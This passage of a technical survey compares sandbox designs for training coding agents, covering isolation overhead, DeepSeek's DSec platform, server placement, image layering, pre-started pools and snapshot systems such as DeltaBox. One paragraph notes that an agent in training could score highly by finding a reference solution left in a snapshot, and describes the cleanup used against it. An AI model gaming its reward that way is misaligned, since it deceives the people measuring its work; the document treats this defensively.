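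A container adds almost no memory overhead. gVisor adds a small, mostly fixed amount for the Sentry, which grows as the program opens more files and network connections. DeepSeek has run 800 virtual machines on one server. That many would take about 2.4 GB with Firecracker, at 3 MB each, and about 105 GB with QEMU, at 131 MB each. These figures exclude each guest's own kernel and page cache. Huang and colleagues attribute the limit on how densely they can pack microVMs to duplicated page cache and free memory that guests don't return to the host.

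**Computation.** A tool call that mostly computes should take about as long in any of these sandboxes. The gVisor project reports no overhead for computation or for access to memory that a program already holds, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor. Agache and colleagues call Firecracker's CPU overhead negligible.

The boundaries differ most in the overhead they add to system calls and file access. In gVisor, every intercepted call adds overhead, so programs that make many small requests slow down most. gVisor's guide names databases and servers of small web pages as bad cases. Most of the guide's tests used an old interception method that gVisor describes as having by far the highest overhead, so they overstate today's overhead. Overhead measured in production is lower. Engineers at Ant Group, writing for gVisor (2021), reported overhead below 1% for 70% of their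 applications and below 3% for another 25%, after much tuning.

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) highlighted the overhead of opening files through gVisor's Gofer, which directfs has since reduced. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a gVisor deployment for healthcare agents, reports overheads of 20–40% for sequential file reads and 2–5 milliseconds for opening a network connection. The delays hardly mattered because those agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. Coding agents read far more files, and *Sandlock* lists build tools among the programs that gVisor slows down or breaks.

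In the coding agents that Zheng and colleagues measured, tool calls took 20% of task time with one model and 35% with another. As a rough estimate, if every tool call took 40% longer, the top of the range for file reads, the tasks would take 8% and 14% longer. Most tool calls also compute, which lowers the figure, but opening many small files can add more overhead than reading a few large ones.

File benchmarks need particular care. *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), a question on gVisor's user forum, describes a disk test in which gVisor ran five to six times faster than a plain container. A sandbox can't be that much faster than the host's disk, so one of the two runs was probably using memory instead.

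Firecracker slows file access only when the guest has to use its virtual disk. Files already in the guest's page cache are unaffected, so a microVM is well suited to a test suite that reads the same files repeatedly. In 2020 a guest could make about 13,000 small random reads per second from a disk capable of 340,000, because Firecracker handled the requests one at a time. A single small read took only 49 microseconds longer than on the bare server. Agache and colleagues expected to fix the throughput limit, so the 2020 figure is a poor guide to current versions.

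### Virtual machines inside virtual machines

A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine, so a renter who wants to run microVMs on it has to start a second hypervisor inside that virtual machine. This is called nested virtualisation.

The processor's virtualisation features directly serve only the cloud provider's hypervisor, which has to imitate them for the renter's hypervisor. When a sandbox triggers a VM exit, such as by reading its virtual disk, the processor returns control to the provider's hypervisor, which passes the event to the renter's. The renter's hypervisor handles the event and tries to resume the sandbox, but resuming is a privileged operation that causes another exit, so one exit turns into several.

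Nesting adds similar overhead to memory use. In an ordinary virtual machine, the processor translates each address twice, once with the guest's tables and once with the hypervisor's. Nesting adds a third layer, which the hardware doesn't support, so the provider's hypervisor merges two of the layers into one table and updates it as the renter's hypervisor changes its own. This slows a sandbox repeatedly as it starts up and touches a lot of new memory, but has very little effect when it computes on memory it already has.

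One of the main reasons Tan and colleagues give for choosing gVisor is that it runs inside ordinary virtual machines, which makes it much cheaper than microVMs. They write that microVMs have to run on bare-metal hosts, meaning whole physical servers with no provider's hypervisor in between. That is too strong, since some cloud providers allow nested virtualisation on some machine types, but nesting can hurt performance. The gVisor guide warns that gVisor's own KVM mode runs poorly when nested. Amazon avoids the problem for Lambda by running Firecracker on bare-metal servers.

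### DeepSeek's four backends

DSec has four kinds of sandbox, which correspond closely to these boundaries: reusable containers (a backend named FnCall), ordinary containers, Firecracker microVMs and full QEMU virtual machines. FnCall cleans up between tasks only on a best-effort basis, so one task could leave something behind for the next.

DeepSeek runs FnCall and ordinary containers inside QEMU virtual machines, each holding many containers. The virtual machine gives the containers a kernel and network stack separate from the host's and adds a second boundary between untrusted code and the hardware. QEMU's 131 MB overhead is small per container when hundreds share it. In DeepSeek's tests, one such virtual machine had 192 hardware threads and 512 GB of memory.

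DeepSeek's microVMs would be nested if it ran them in the same way, so for its tests the company ran them directly on physical servers. Avoiding nesting may also be one reason why DSec sends only container tasks to rented cloud machines when its own servers are busy. Huang and colleagues attribute this rule to which container images they have copied to the cloud, but a microVM there would also need either a bare-metal server or nesting.

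Amazon once used a similar arrangement for Lambda, running each function in a container and giving each customer separate virtual machines. Agache and colleagues write that containers forced Amazon to choose between security and compatibility, and that it was hard to pack work efficiently into virtual machines of fixed size. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) adds that customers wanted faster scaling than ordinary virtual machines allowed. The packing problem is smaller for DeepSeek because all the jobs are its own and can share a large virtual machine.

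### Which services chose what

Companies that sell sandboxes to the public mostly give each sandbox its own kernel. Wu and colleagues list E2B, which runs its sandboxes on Firecracker, and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for hosting agents, as services that use microVMs. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed more than twenty products and found microVMs at Vercel, Deno and Sprites as well, while Daytona offers both shared-kernel sandboxes and microVMs. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, and reports that this was the strongest isolation that still started fast enough, a reason that probably applies to the other services too. The design also let the host offer the guest only a few chosen channels.

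Google uses gVisor for various services of its own, and Young and colleagues described it in 2019 as the basis of Google's serverless platform. Google Cloud doesn't name the mechanism behind the newer sandboxes that an agent can start inside a Cloud Run container. Google already isolates the surrounding instance, so these sandboxes mainly protect the customer's agent from the code it generates.

On developers' own computers, most sandboxes share the host's kernel. Prasakis counts the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini among the products that rely on the operating system's own controls or on a language runtime. Docker Sandboxes uses microVMs instead. A developer's laptop has only one tenant, and developers want the agent to work with the files and tools already there.

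### Whether a plain container is enough

Plain containers make the most sense inside a company that trains its own models and has no rival customers on its servers. They start quickly and run the software that most repositories need. They also use a real Linux kernel, which avoids the subtle differences that Tencent had to track down in gVisor. A server can hold more of them, by a ratio of four to one in the highest single-server counts that DeepSeek reports and two to one in its one-day sample. The two kinds of sandbox do different work, so these ratios may overstate how much the stronger boundary reduces density.

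A shared kernel is usually criticized as a security risk, but it is also a reliability risk, even when all the code on the server is trusted. One of DeepSeek's agents ran `grep` over the whole file tree from the root directory. The search read a special file that exposes kernel memory records, which triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. In another case, an agent working on a security exercise crashed the kernel by running its attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to a separate target machine. In a microVM, either mistake would have ended only one sandbox, but in a container it can end every sandbox on the same kernel, including rollouts that have been running for hours.

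Tighter filters solve only part of the problem, because `grep` did nothing but read files, and a filter that blocked reading files would be useless. DeepSeek added access rules for files and sockets, but Huang and colleagues say these do not protect against kernel bugs in general.

A plain container directly on a physical server is therefore a weak choice for agent code, even with a single trusted tenant. A container inside a virtual machine is much easier to justify, as long as the operator can tolerate losing everything in that virtual machine at once. The main decision is then how many containers share a virtual machine. Smaller virtual machines lose less in a crash but leave more memory stranded inside them. Huang and colleagues also separate users from one another to contain kernel faults, and accept lower density as a result.

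When customers don't trust one another, the sensible group size is one, which leaves a choice between gVisor and a microVM. A company that owns its servers can run microVMs without nesting and gets real Linux behaviour from the guest's kernel. A company that rents ordinary cloud machines has good reason to prefer gVisor, if it tests its own workload as thoroughly as Tencent did. Prasakis cautions that the strength of any boundary depends on the threat model and on how well its developers built it. A separate kernel also doesn't stop code from leaving through an open network connection.

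## Creating thousands of sandboxes at once

Isolation usually adds little to a sandbox's startup time. Long waits come from crowded servers and from files that haven't arrived yet, and both get worse when a training job requests thousands of sandboxes in a short time.

### From request to first command

A training program creates a DSec sandbox through a Python library. Its request names the kind of sandbox, an image (the packaged set of files the sandbox starts with), processor and memory limits, the outside services the sandbox may contact, and how long it may sit idle before the platform deletes it. Huang and colleagues describe what happens next:

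1. An identity service checks who is asking and whether they may create sandboxes. Each project has a quota. Its members, including agents, can pass part of that quota to a sub-project, but they can't grant permissions they don't hold.
2. The placement engine picks a server, using load figures that another program, the watcher, collects from every server at intervals.
3. The API server, DSec's entry point, forwards the request to the edge, the management program on the chosen server. The edge checks how much room the server has at that moment and refuses the request if there isn't enough.
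4. The edge sets up the sandbox's storage, installs its network rules and launches the container or virtual machine.
5. A proxy inside the sandbox opens a channel to the edge, and the sandbox is ready for its first command.

DSec stores almost none of this centrally. Each sandbox's ID includes the server it runs on, so any copy of the API server can forward a later command without looking the sandbox up. The watcher can rebuild its state after a restart by polling the servers again. DeepSeek can therefore add copies of these programs as load grows. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the reply to a creation request identifies the cluster that owns the sandbox and later commands go directly to that cluster.

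Creating sandboxes through a shared control system can fail long before the servers are full. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon built on Kubernetes, open-source software for running containers across many servers. Every new sandbox must go through the cluster's request checks, scheduler and network address assignment, which other teams' jobs also use. When 16 client programs requested a total of 10,000 sandboxes from an open-source sandbox manager, only 1,124 became usable. Retrying failed requests raised that to 6,459, and all 10,000 succeeded only when the clients also spaced out their requests.

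Sandman, which paces its requests by default, delivered half of the 10,000 sandboxes in 116 seconds and all of them in 308 seconds. The best-tuned version of the open-source manager took 547 seconds. Amazon's engineers acknowledge that they tuned their own system more than its rivals, and they ran most configurations only once.

Sandman's result works out to about 32 sandboxes per second, compared with DSec's peak of 5,000. Amazon timed each sandbox until its first command succeeded, which is stricter than counting creations, but that can't explain a gap this large. DeepSeek built its control programs for this one job, while Amazon had to share a cluster without disrupting it.

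Bursts also leave sandboxes behind. If a request times out and the caller tries again, the first request may still succeed and create a sandbox that nobody will use or delete. In one Amazon stress test, 5,904 abandoned sandboxes remained until the job ended. Sandman now tracks every such request until it finishes, then deletes the sandbox or saves it for later. DSec eventually removes abandoned sandboxes using the idle limit set in the original request.

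### Choosing a server

DSec's placement engine discards servers that are unhealthy or lack the required hardware. It then samples a few of the remaining servers at random and picks the least loaded.

Purely random placement is simpler but spreads work unevenly. If 32,000 sandboxes land at random on 160 servers, the average server gets 200 and the busiest probably gets about 240. If the engine instead picks the less loaded of two random servers for each sandbox, the busiest should end up only a few above 200.

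*The Power of Two Random Choices*, by Mitzenmacher, Richa and Sitaraman, describes the classical version of this result, which concerns balls and bins. If n balls are thrown into n bins at random, the fullest bin holds about log n / log log n balls. Azar, Broder, Karlin and Upfal proved that if each ball instead goes to the emptiest of d random bins, with d at least 2, the fullest bin holds about log log n / log d balls, plus a constant. This maximum grows far more slowly with n, and d appears only in the divisor, so going from one choice to two helps much more than going from two to three.

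Sandboxes are eventually removed, unlike the balls in the balls-into-bins model. Mitzenmacher's *The Power of Two Choices in Randomized Load Balancing* (2001) analyses a system in which tasks leave when they finish. It has a large number of servers that each handle one task at a time, and tasks arrive at a fraction λ of the rate the servers can handle. If each task goes to one server chosen at random, the share of servers holding at least i tasks is λ^i. If it goes to the less loaded of two servers chosen at random, the share is λ^(2^i − 1). At 90% load, 59% of servers hold five or more tasks with one choice, compared with about 4% with two.

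Sampling two servers instead of one squares the chance that a new task lands on a busy server. If a tenth of the servers already have four or more tasks, a new task joins one of them only one time in a hundred, because both sampled servers have to be that busy. At 90% load, the average task takes 10 times its own running time to finish, including waiting, when one server is sampled, 2.6 times with two and 2.0 times with three. These figures don't apply to DSec, because a sandbox server runs many tasks at once, but the squaring still applies.

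Comparing all the servers and choosing the least loaded works only if the load figures are current. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers whose posted loads were out of date. Sending every task to the server with the lowest posted load did worse than choosing at random, even when the figures were only slightly old, because every task that arrived between two updates went to the same few servers. Picking two servers at random and using the one with the lower posted load did best over a wide range of delays. A single random choice did best only when the figures were very old.

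DSec's load figures go out of date quickly. At 5,000 creations per second, a figure one second old omits about 31 new sandboxes on the average server. The placement engine partly corrects for this by adding its own recent placements to the watcher's latest figures. Mitzenmacher tested a similar method, in which each task adds itself to the posted load of the server it picks, and found that it could outperform choosing the less loaded of two random servers when updates were slow.

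However, DeepSeek runs several placement engines, which don't share information about what they have placed, so each still underestimates the load. The edge therefore checks the exact state of its own server and rejects the sandbox if memory or processor time is critically short. DSec then tries another server, so a wrong estimate leads to a second attempt instead of overloading a server full of running tasks.

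In Amazon's measurements, uneven placement slowed some sandbox creations and caused network failures. Yan and colleagues created 1,000 sandboxes on a cluster with 375 eligible servers. The default Kubernetes scheduler put as many as 65 on one server, and 254 sandboxes initially failed to get a network address. With a rule that spread them out, no server got more than three and none failed. The slowest 1% of creations took at least 57 seconds under the default scheduler and at least 8 seconds with spreading. The median wait from request fell only from 62 seconds to 56, because most of it came from the deliberate pacing. The team ran each batch only once.

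### More images than a server can hold

An image for a coding task contains a Linux installation, a repository and everything needed to build and test it, and is often several gigabytes. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 base images, which supply the operating system and programming languages, and 102,171 workspaces, which supply a task's repository and its dependencies. Together with the microVMs' files, these took up more than 130 TB. The machines in Huang and colleagues' tests each had 3.4 to 5.8 TB of local disk, which could hold a few percent of that data.

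Keeping recently used images on each server helps if many sandboxes share an image. Within one DeepSeek task, though, the median container image serves three sandboxes and the median microVM image serves one. Three sandboxes placed at random on 160 servers land on three different servers about 98% of the time, and each server then has to fetch the image.

Most of the container image data fetched for sandboxes goes unused. In a sample of images, sandboxes read from 4.2% of the data for JavaScript projects to 13.3% for Go. The Python images held 6.0 GB, and their sandboxes read about 360 MB of it.

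Amazon's training runs, by contrast, created an average of about 26,000 sandboxes each from between 24 and 88 images. Each image therefore served hundreds of sandboxes, and a server could reuse one it had already downloaded. The median creation took 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Yan and colleagues decided against loading images piecemeal because that would require extra software on every server. This seems right for a few dozen popular images, but it would work badly for DeepSeek.

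### Stacking layers instead of rebuilding images

The files in a DeepSeek sandbox come from a base image, a workspace, and toolkits such as the harness. These parts change at different times, and the toolkits change often. About two thirds of sandboxes need a workspace or toolkit on top of the base image. If engineers combine all the parts into one image, a change to any part requires rebuilding every image that contains it. With N workspaces, updating m base images can take up to m·N rebuilds, and a new release of one toolkit could require as many as 102,171. If the parts are separate, updating m base images takes m rebuilds, and updating one toolkit takes one.

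The programs in the sandbox still need a single file tree. Linux can provide one with overlayfs, a feature that presents a stack of folders as one. DSec puts the base image at the bottom, the workspace above it and the toolkits above that, all read-only, with an empty writable folder on top. When the test runner opens a file, the kernel uses the copy in the highest layer that has one. When the agent edits a file, the kernel first copies it into the writable folder and changes the copy. The layers underneath don't change, so hundreds of sandboxes can share them.

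Simpler ways of adding a toolkit have drawbacks. Mounting its folder directly in the sandbox's file tree hides whatever the base image had at that location. A read-only mount also breaks tools that write to their own installation folder, as Python does when it saves compiled files. Shipping the toolkit as a compressed archive avoids both problems, but each sandbox must unpack its own copy.

DeepSeek stores the layers in EROFS, a read-only Linux file system. EROFS compresses files, but the kernel can decompress just the blocks that a program reads. Docker, the standard container software, had no way to insert extra layers when creating a container, so Huang and colleagues added one in 30 lines of code. Each layer takes time to attach, so they also merge small neighbouring layers in advance. A microVM receives the layers as read-only disks, and its own kernel stacks them.

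The team ran the same evaluation tasks with mounted layers and with archives. They replaced the model with a recorded sequence of tool calls, so the two runs differed only in how the sandboxes received the workspace and toolkits. The tasks finished in 45 minutes with mounted layers and 79 minutes with archives, and the archive run wrote about 5.5 times as much data to disk. Peak processor use was higher with the layers only because more sandboxes were working at the same time.

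### Loading files when a program reads them

Layers make images easier to maintain, but a server would still have to download them. DSec avoids most of this downloading by leaving the data on 3FS, a file system that DeepSeek had built for its training jobs and that spreads data over tens of storage servers. 3FS handles large reads and writes quickly but small scattered ones poorly, so DSec is designed to send it as few small ones as possible.

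Suppose the agent's test runner opens the file that holds the date tests. To find the file, the kernel makes many small reads of metadata, which records what files exist and where their contents are stored. DSec copies the metadata to the server's own disk before the container starts, so these reads don't use the network. The test runner then reads the file's contents. If they aren't in the page cache, the kernel fetches them from 3FS, along with neighbouring blocks that the program will probably need soon. Another container that shares the layer and the kernel can then read the data from memory. Anything the test runner writes, such as a log, goes to the local disk.

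MicroVMs need a slightly different method for their writable disks, which use an ordinary Linux file system that mixes metadata with data. DSec fetches these disks in 256 KB pieces and keeps each piece on the server's own disk, so that one small read doesn't lead to a long series of network reads.

Huang and colleagues tested on-demand loading with a burst of 8,192 containers on ten servers. The containers ran real evaluation tasks that needed many different multi-gigabyte images. They compared on-demand loading with downloading each image in full before starting the container, and with an ideal case in which every image was already on the server.

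| | Time to finish all tasks | Data written to disk, per server |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on demand | about 35 minutes | about 700 GB |
| Full download first | over 60 minutes | over 1,600 GB |
| Images already on the server | about 35 minutes | about 600 GB |

Loading images on demand matched the ideal case. With full downloads, the servers spent much of the first 20 minutes fetching and unpacking images while tasks waited to start.

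Ten servers can't strain a storage system built for a far larger fleet, so the experiment doesn't show how 3FS performs when 160 servers start sandboxes together. DeepSeek's daily use of the method is better evidence of that. The comparison also leaves out systems in which servers pass image data to one another, the usual remedy for an overloaded image store. On-demand loading also keeps sandboxes dependent on the storage network while they run. If the network stalls, a sandbox may stall in the middle of a test run, whereas one with a complete local image no longer needs the network.

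### Overflow to rented machines

The same file format lets DeepSeek run sandboxes on rented cloud machines when its own are full. The cloud machines run the same container software and read the same EROFS layers, but from a file system in the cloud. Getting the images there is difficult because copying everything would be slow and expensive, and fetching files from DeepSeek's own data centre during a burst would add to the load that the cloud machines are meant to relieve.

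Huang and colleagues analyzed production records of which image files sandboxes had read and found that a deduplicated set of 30 TB covers the files read by 70% of container tasks. DeepSeek copies this set to the cloud ahead of time. A task may go to a rented machine only if the set contains all the images it needs, so the other 30% always run on the company's own servers. Rented machines can therefore do little to relieve a burst of mostly new or unusual tasks.

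The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a service that spreads the load more widely, using capacity in several locations and from several providers. A gateway sends each creation request to one of several independent clusters. Each cluster fetches images in pieces from a standard image store, so the service doesn't need a separate set of approved images, though a sandbox far from the store probably waits longer for its files.

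### Starting sandboxes in advance

An operator can also start sandboxes before anyone asks for them. DSec does this for its reusable FnCall containers. For tasks that test code on a GPU, DeepSeek also keeps Python processes waiting with their libraries already loaded.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping pools of sandboxes at several stages of preparation. The first stage has only the basic software running, and later stages add the task's tools, then the repository, then its installed packages. The scheduler should then consider what each waiting sandbox already contains. A more fully prepared sandbox saves more time but suits fewer tasks. With only three sandboxes per image, a fully prepared pool at DeepSeek would hold nearly as many kinds of sandbox as there are tasks.

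Yan and colleagues tested a pool in three pairs of training runs. In each pair, one run created the sandboxes that grade the agent's work on demand, and the other drew them from a pool. The pool cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds. But its idle sandboxes raised total reserved processor time to 2.46 times that of the on-demand runs, and the researchers could not show that training went faster. The runs with a pool reached their 24th training step 9.4% sooner, but in two of the three pairs most of that lead came from the first step, where the gap was far larger than the time the pool could have saved. Over the later steps, the runs with a pool were on average 8.7 seconds faster per step, with a confidence interval from 38.4 seconds faster to 21.0 seconds slower.

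Shorter waits probably did so little because other rollouts continue while one waits for its grade. Amazon creates sandboxes on demand by default and offers the pool as an option. The pool in the experiment kept idle sandboxes for up to 35 minutes. When the researchers replayed their records with a five-minute limit, they estimated that the pool would still have served about 95% of requests with roughly half the idle time.

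Reusing a sandbox saves creating a new one, but changes left by one task may affect the next. Restoring the repository with Git isn't enough, because tests also change installed packages, system files and background processes. Sandman records the state of all these when it creates a grading sandbox. Afterwards it checks for changes and either restores the recorded state or deletes the sandbox. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, only 8 of 64,199 checks required a new sandbox. On SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks of the same kind, 23.7% did, often because the tests had rebuilt files and the check detected the changes.

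### Predicting the next sandbox from the model's output

*SpecBox* (Zhang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) aims to get most of a pool's speed without its overhead by starting each sandbox just before it is needed. The agents in the study use many separate tools, such as a web browser, a code notebook and a database, each in its own container. Most of the 32 tools tested take 2–4 seconds to start, and the slowest take nearly 20. An ordinary harness starts a container only after the model has finished writing its tool call. But the harness receives the text in small pieces as the model writes it, and this text often describes the next action before the call begins. SpecBox uses it to start the container while the model is still writing.

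SpecBox uses two detectors. One counts words in the text that are typical of each tool, and starts a tool's container once it has found two of that tool's words. In 100 trial runs, acting on one word picked the wrong tool 20 times, and waiting for three left too little time to start the container. The average wait was 787 milliseconds with one word, 323 with two and 622 with three. The other detector compares all the text so far with descriptions of the tools, using word statistics instead of a neural network. It is more accurate but usually needs more text. SpecBox starts a container as soon as either detector picks a tool, which gave an average wait of 124 milliseconds, compared with 394 when both had to agree.

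A slow container may need a longer head start than the model's writing time allows. SpecBox therefore also makes a guess while the previous tool is still running, based on which tools have followed one another before. It estimates the probability that tool j follows tool i as

(C_ij + 1) / Σ_k (C_ik + 1),

where C_ij is the number of times j has followed i, and the sum runs over all the tools. Adding 1 to every count makes the estimate cautious when there is little history. Suppose that a document reader has followed a paper search 8 times out of 9. With 32 tools, the estimate is only 9/41, or 22%. After 80 times out of 90, it is 81/122, or 66%. SpecBox starts a container early only if the estimate is at least 60% and the container is slow to start, and it starts no more than one per step. It runs nothing inside until the model makes the call, so a wrong guess wastes memory and processor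 time but doesn't affect the agent's work.

Zhang and colleagues replayed 200 recorded sessions on one 16-core server. At the highest load, 99% of sessions finished within 88.7 seconds, compared with 257.2 seconds when containers started only on request. Peak memory was 49.4 GiB, compared with 40.4 GiB when starting containers on request and 80.6 GiB when keeping every tool running. They report a 45.9% memory saving over keeping every tool running, but their figures give 39%.

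Part of SpecBox's speed-up comes from reusing the results of earlier calls that look similar enough and from passing large files through shared memory, rather than from prediction. Reuse would be risky for a coding agent, which runs the same test command before and after an edit to see whether the result changes. The recorded sessions may also be easier to predict than real ones, because a language model planned them to use the 32 tools evenly.

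The method suits assistants that switch among many tools. A coding agent usually works in one sandbox throughout, so the method can hide only one startup delay. A training job benefits even less from prediction, because the program that launches it already has the list of tasks and can request their sandboxes as early as needed.

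## Saving, pausing and copying a running sandbox

As an agent works, its sandbox can build up useful state that was not in the image it started from, such as a half-finished fix, a compiled project or a running database. A snapshot is a saved copy of this state. It lets an operator stop the sandbox and resume it later, return it to an earlier point, or start several identical sandboxes.

### What a snapshot has to hold

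The simplest snapshot records only the disk, so it keeps edited files and installed packages but loses everything that running programs hold in memory. A full Firecracker snapshot keeps both disk and memory. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the documentation for a service that launches microVMs from snapshots, lists the memory of every running process, the root file system, and any open network connections, file handles and pipes. Brooker (2022), a co-author of the Firecracker paper, adds the state of the virtual devices and the processor's registers. The registers record which instruction comes next and the values in use, so the restored machine continues mid-program instead of booting.

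A saved sandbox's disk and memory must come from the same moment. If a harness undoes an agent's edits by resetting the repository with Git, a Python session that has already loaded the edited code keeps running the edited version. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how long it takes to avoid this by restarting the processes and repeating every earlier command. Each return to an earlier state took 14.2 seconds on average, and copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time.

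Network connections are the hardest part to save, because some of each connection's state is on another computer. Firecracker's documentation warns that a restored guest may lose packets and connections.

### Loading memory as programs touch it

A microVM with 4 GB of memory can produce a 4 GB memory file, which takes two seconds to read even at 2 GB per second. To avoid this delay, a new Firecracker process restores the registers and devices, maps the memory file into its own address space without reading it, and resumes the guest. When the guest touches a page (a 4 KB unit of memory) that isn't loaded yet, the processor raises a page fault, the host's kernel reads the page from the file, and the guest continues. Firecracker's *Handling snapshot memory loading* also describes an option to have a separate program load the pages, using a Linux feature named userfaultfd. QEMU's *Fast Snapshot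 Load* uses the same feature for full virtual machines.

The guest resumes almost at once, but its first seconds can be slow because it has to wait for each page the first time it uses it. Suppose the first command after a restore uses 200 MB of memory, or about 49,000 pages. If each page takes 100 microseconds to fetch from a solid-state disk and the guest needs them one after another, the command spends about 5 seconds waiting. Reading all 200 MB in a single sequential read at 2 GB per second would take 0.1 seconds. Kernels shorten the wait by reading neighbouring pages together, but the pages a program needs are often scattered across the file.

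Prefetching loads memory pages before the guest accesses them. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues, 2021) presents REAP, which records the pages a microVM uses after a restore, stores them together in one file, and loads that file at the start of later restores. REAP was designed for serverless functions, which do much the same work on every run. An agent's sandbox runs whatever command the model issues next, so a recording probably helps most with the pages every command uses, such as those of the guest's kernel and shell.

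### Returning to an earlier state

Most operators rarely save a sandbox, but an agent that searches for a solution may need to save and restore at every step. If the agent fixing the date bug has several possible repairs, it can use tree search: it tries one, runs the tests, and returns to an earlier state to try another if the result looks poor. Monte Carlo tree search, the method used in the DeltaBox tests, keeps a score for each visited state and uses the scores to choose where to branch next. A text-only agent can backtrack by deleting part of its prompt, but an agent that has run a command such as `rm` must also restore the sandbox to undo it.

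Parallel training involves copying a sandbox's state rather than restoring an earlier one. A common reinforcement learning method starts many independent rollouts from the same prepared sandbox. Some newer methods also branch from the middle of a rollout, so the branches share the work already done.

DeltaBox, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, keeps the overhead of both operations low by saving only what has changed. In the searches that Dong and colleagues analyzed, an average step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

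DeltaBox stores files in read-only layers under a writable one, as DSec does. At each save, it freezes the writable layer and puts an empty one on top. To return to an earlier state, it selects the layers that existed then and adds a new writable one. Standard overlayfs fixes its layers when the file system is attached, and reattaching it while the agent has files open either fails or leaves the agent using the old layers. DeltaBox therefore adds about 1,800 lines of code to overlayfs to let it switch layers while programs run. A switch takes 0.19 milliseconds, however far back the search goes.

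For memory, DeltaBox relies on `fork`, the system call that duplicates a process. The kernel copies only the tables that record where the process's memory is. The two processes share the memory itself, and when one of them writes to a page, the kernel gives it a private copy of that page. A save and a later return work as follows:

1. The agent finishes an action and its process forks. DeltaBox freezes the new process as a template, while the original sends its next request to the model.
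2. While the agent waits for the model, CRIU, a Linux tool that writes a process's state to disk, saves the memory pages that have changed since the last save.
3. To return to this point, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches the file layers and forks the template. The new process continues from the instruction after the save.
4. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to free memory, it rebuilds the process from CRIU's files, loading pages as the process touches them.

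Forking is unsafe for many agent programs because `fork` copies only the thread that calls it. A Python program that calls a model usually has other threads managing its connections, and a copy would inherit their locks and half-open connections without the threads. DeltaBox therefore keeps the connections in a separate proxy process that it never copies. If other threads or child processes, such as a development server the agent started, are still running during a save, DeltaBox skips the template and relies on CRIU, which can save the whole group of processes.

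Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with five alternatives on searches from SWE-bench Verified. Each search had 30 rounds and averaged 26 saves and 28 restores.

| Method | Average save | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, repeat earlier commands | 313 ms, once per search | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker's incremental snapshots, with a disk snapshot | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU, with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
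| CubeSandbox, a platform that snapshots whole virtual machines | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox took 9.3 milliseconds to restore from CRIU's files instead of a template. Its saves didn't delay the agent, because they finished while the agent waited for the model. The CRIU baseline also did most of its work during that wait, but still delayed the agent by 91 milliseconds per save. E2B and CubeSandbox had to pause the whole virtual machine to save.

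After a restore, E2B and CubeSandbox spent more than half of the time waiting for the agent inside the resumed machine to respond. This wait probably includes some of the page loading described above. DeltaBox avoids it because its virtual machine never stops.

Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total search time with E2B, 46.3% with CubeSandbox and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The E2B and CubeSandbox shares are large partly because the model was fast. By the averages in the table, E2B added about 40 seconds per search, which implies that the model and tools together took about a minute for 30 rounds. If they took ten seconds per round, E2B's share would fall to about 12%.

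The same caution applies more strongly to training. DeltaBox created up to 64 copies of a sandbox at 0.55–5.1 milliseconds each, and a full launch was 10 to 25 times faster than with E2B or CubeSandbox. Dong and colleagues calculate that GPUs would be busy for 95–97% of a training step with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox. But their figures imply that the model generated a batch of 64 rollouts in little more than three seconds. At DeepSeek, the median container lifetime is 17.4 minutes, so the few seconds saved at the start would be well under 1% of it. Fast copying therefore matters much more for methods that branch repeatedly within a rollout than for those that branch once at the start.

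DeltaBox also gains speed by separating branches less strictly. It runs all the branches of a task as processes in one virtual machine, while E2B and CubeSandbox give each branch its own. A kernel crash like the one `grep` caused at DeepSeek would therefore end every branch. The only files DeltaBox saves are those in the task's repository, so a package the agent installs elsewhere in the virtual machine would survive a rollback.

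Frozen templates use memory too. With no limit on their number, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 saves. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and delete those that the search can no longer reach. It can also skip saving after commands that only read files, and repeat those commands if the search returns to that point. Saves after such commands made up 77% of all saves in one test. TideSand, the scheduler that Li and colleagues built, also rolls back selected tool calls.

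### Snapshots in DeepSeek's training runs

DeepSeek saves sandboxes much less often. It uses disk snapshots to create new training environments, which agents build because people can't make enough of them by hand. An agent installs software and sets up a task in an ordinary DSec sandbox, then calls `pack_diff`, which saves the changes made to the disk. DSec can start new sandboxes from the result without a separate system for building images. In one week, DeepSeek's microVMs used 4,889 snapshots.

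A snapshot of a working session can include data its creator did not mean to keep. For example, the agent that builds a coding task may have written the reference solution in the same sandbox, and an agent in training would score highly by finding it. Huang and colleagues therefore delete leftover data from the writable layer before packing, and give the agents that build environments different accounts from the agents that use them. A separate internal platform checks the quality of each environment before training jobs receive it.

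DeepSeek also saves sandboxes when a training job loses its GPUs to other work, because they would otherwise sit idle in memory until the job resumes. If each of the 32,000 sandboxes in one of the largest jobs used 0.66 GB, the average available per sandbox at the platform's peak, they would take up 21 TB, or about 8% of the unit's memory. The training program has DSec pause all of the job's sandboxes, and each one resumes automatically at its next request.

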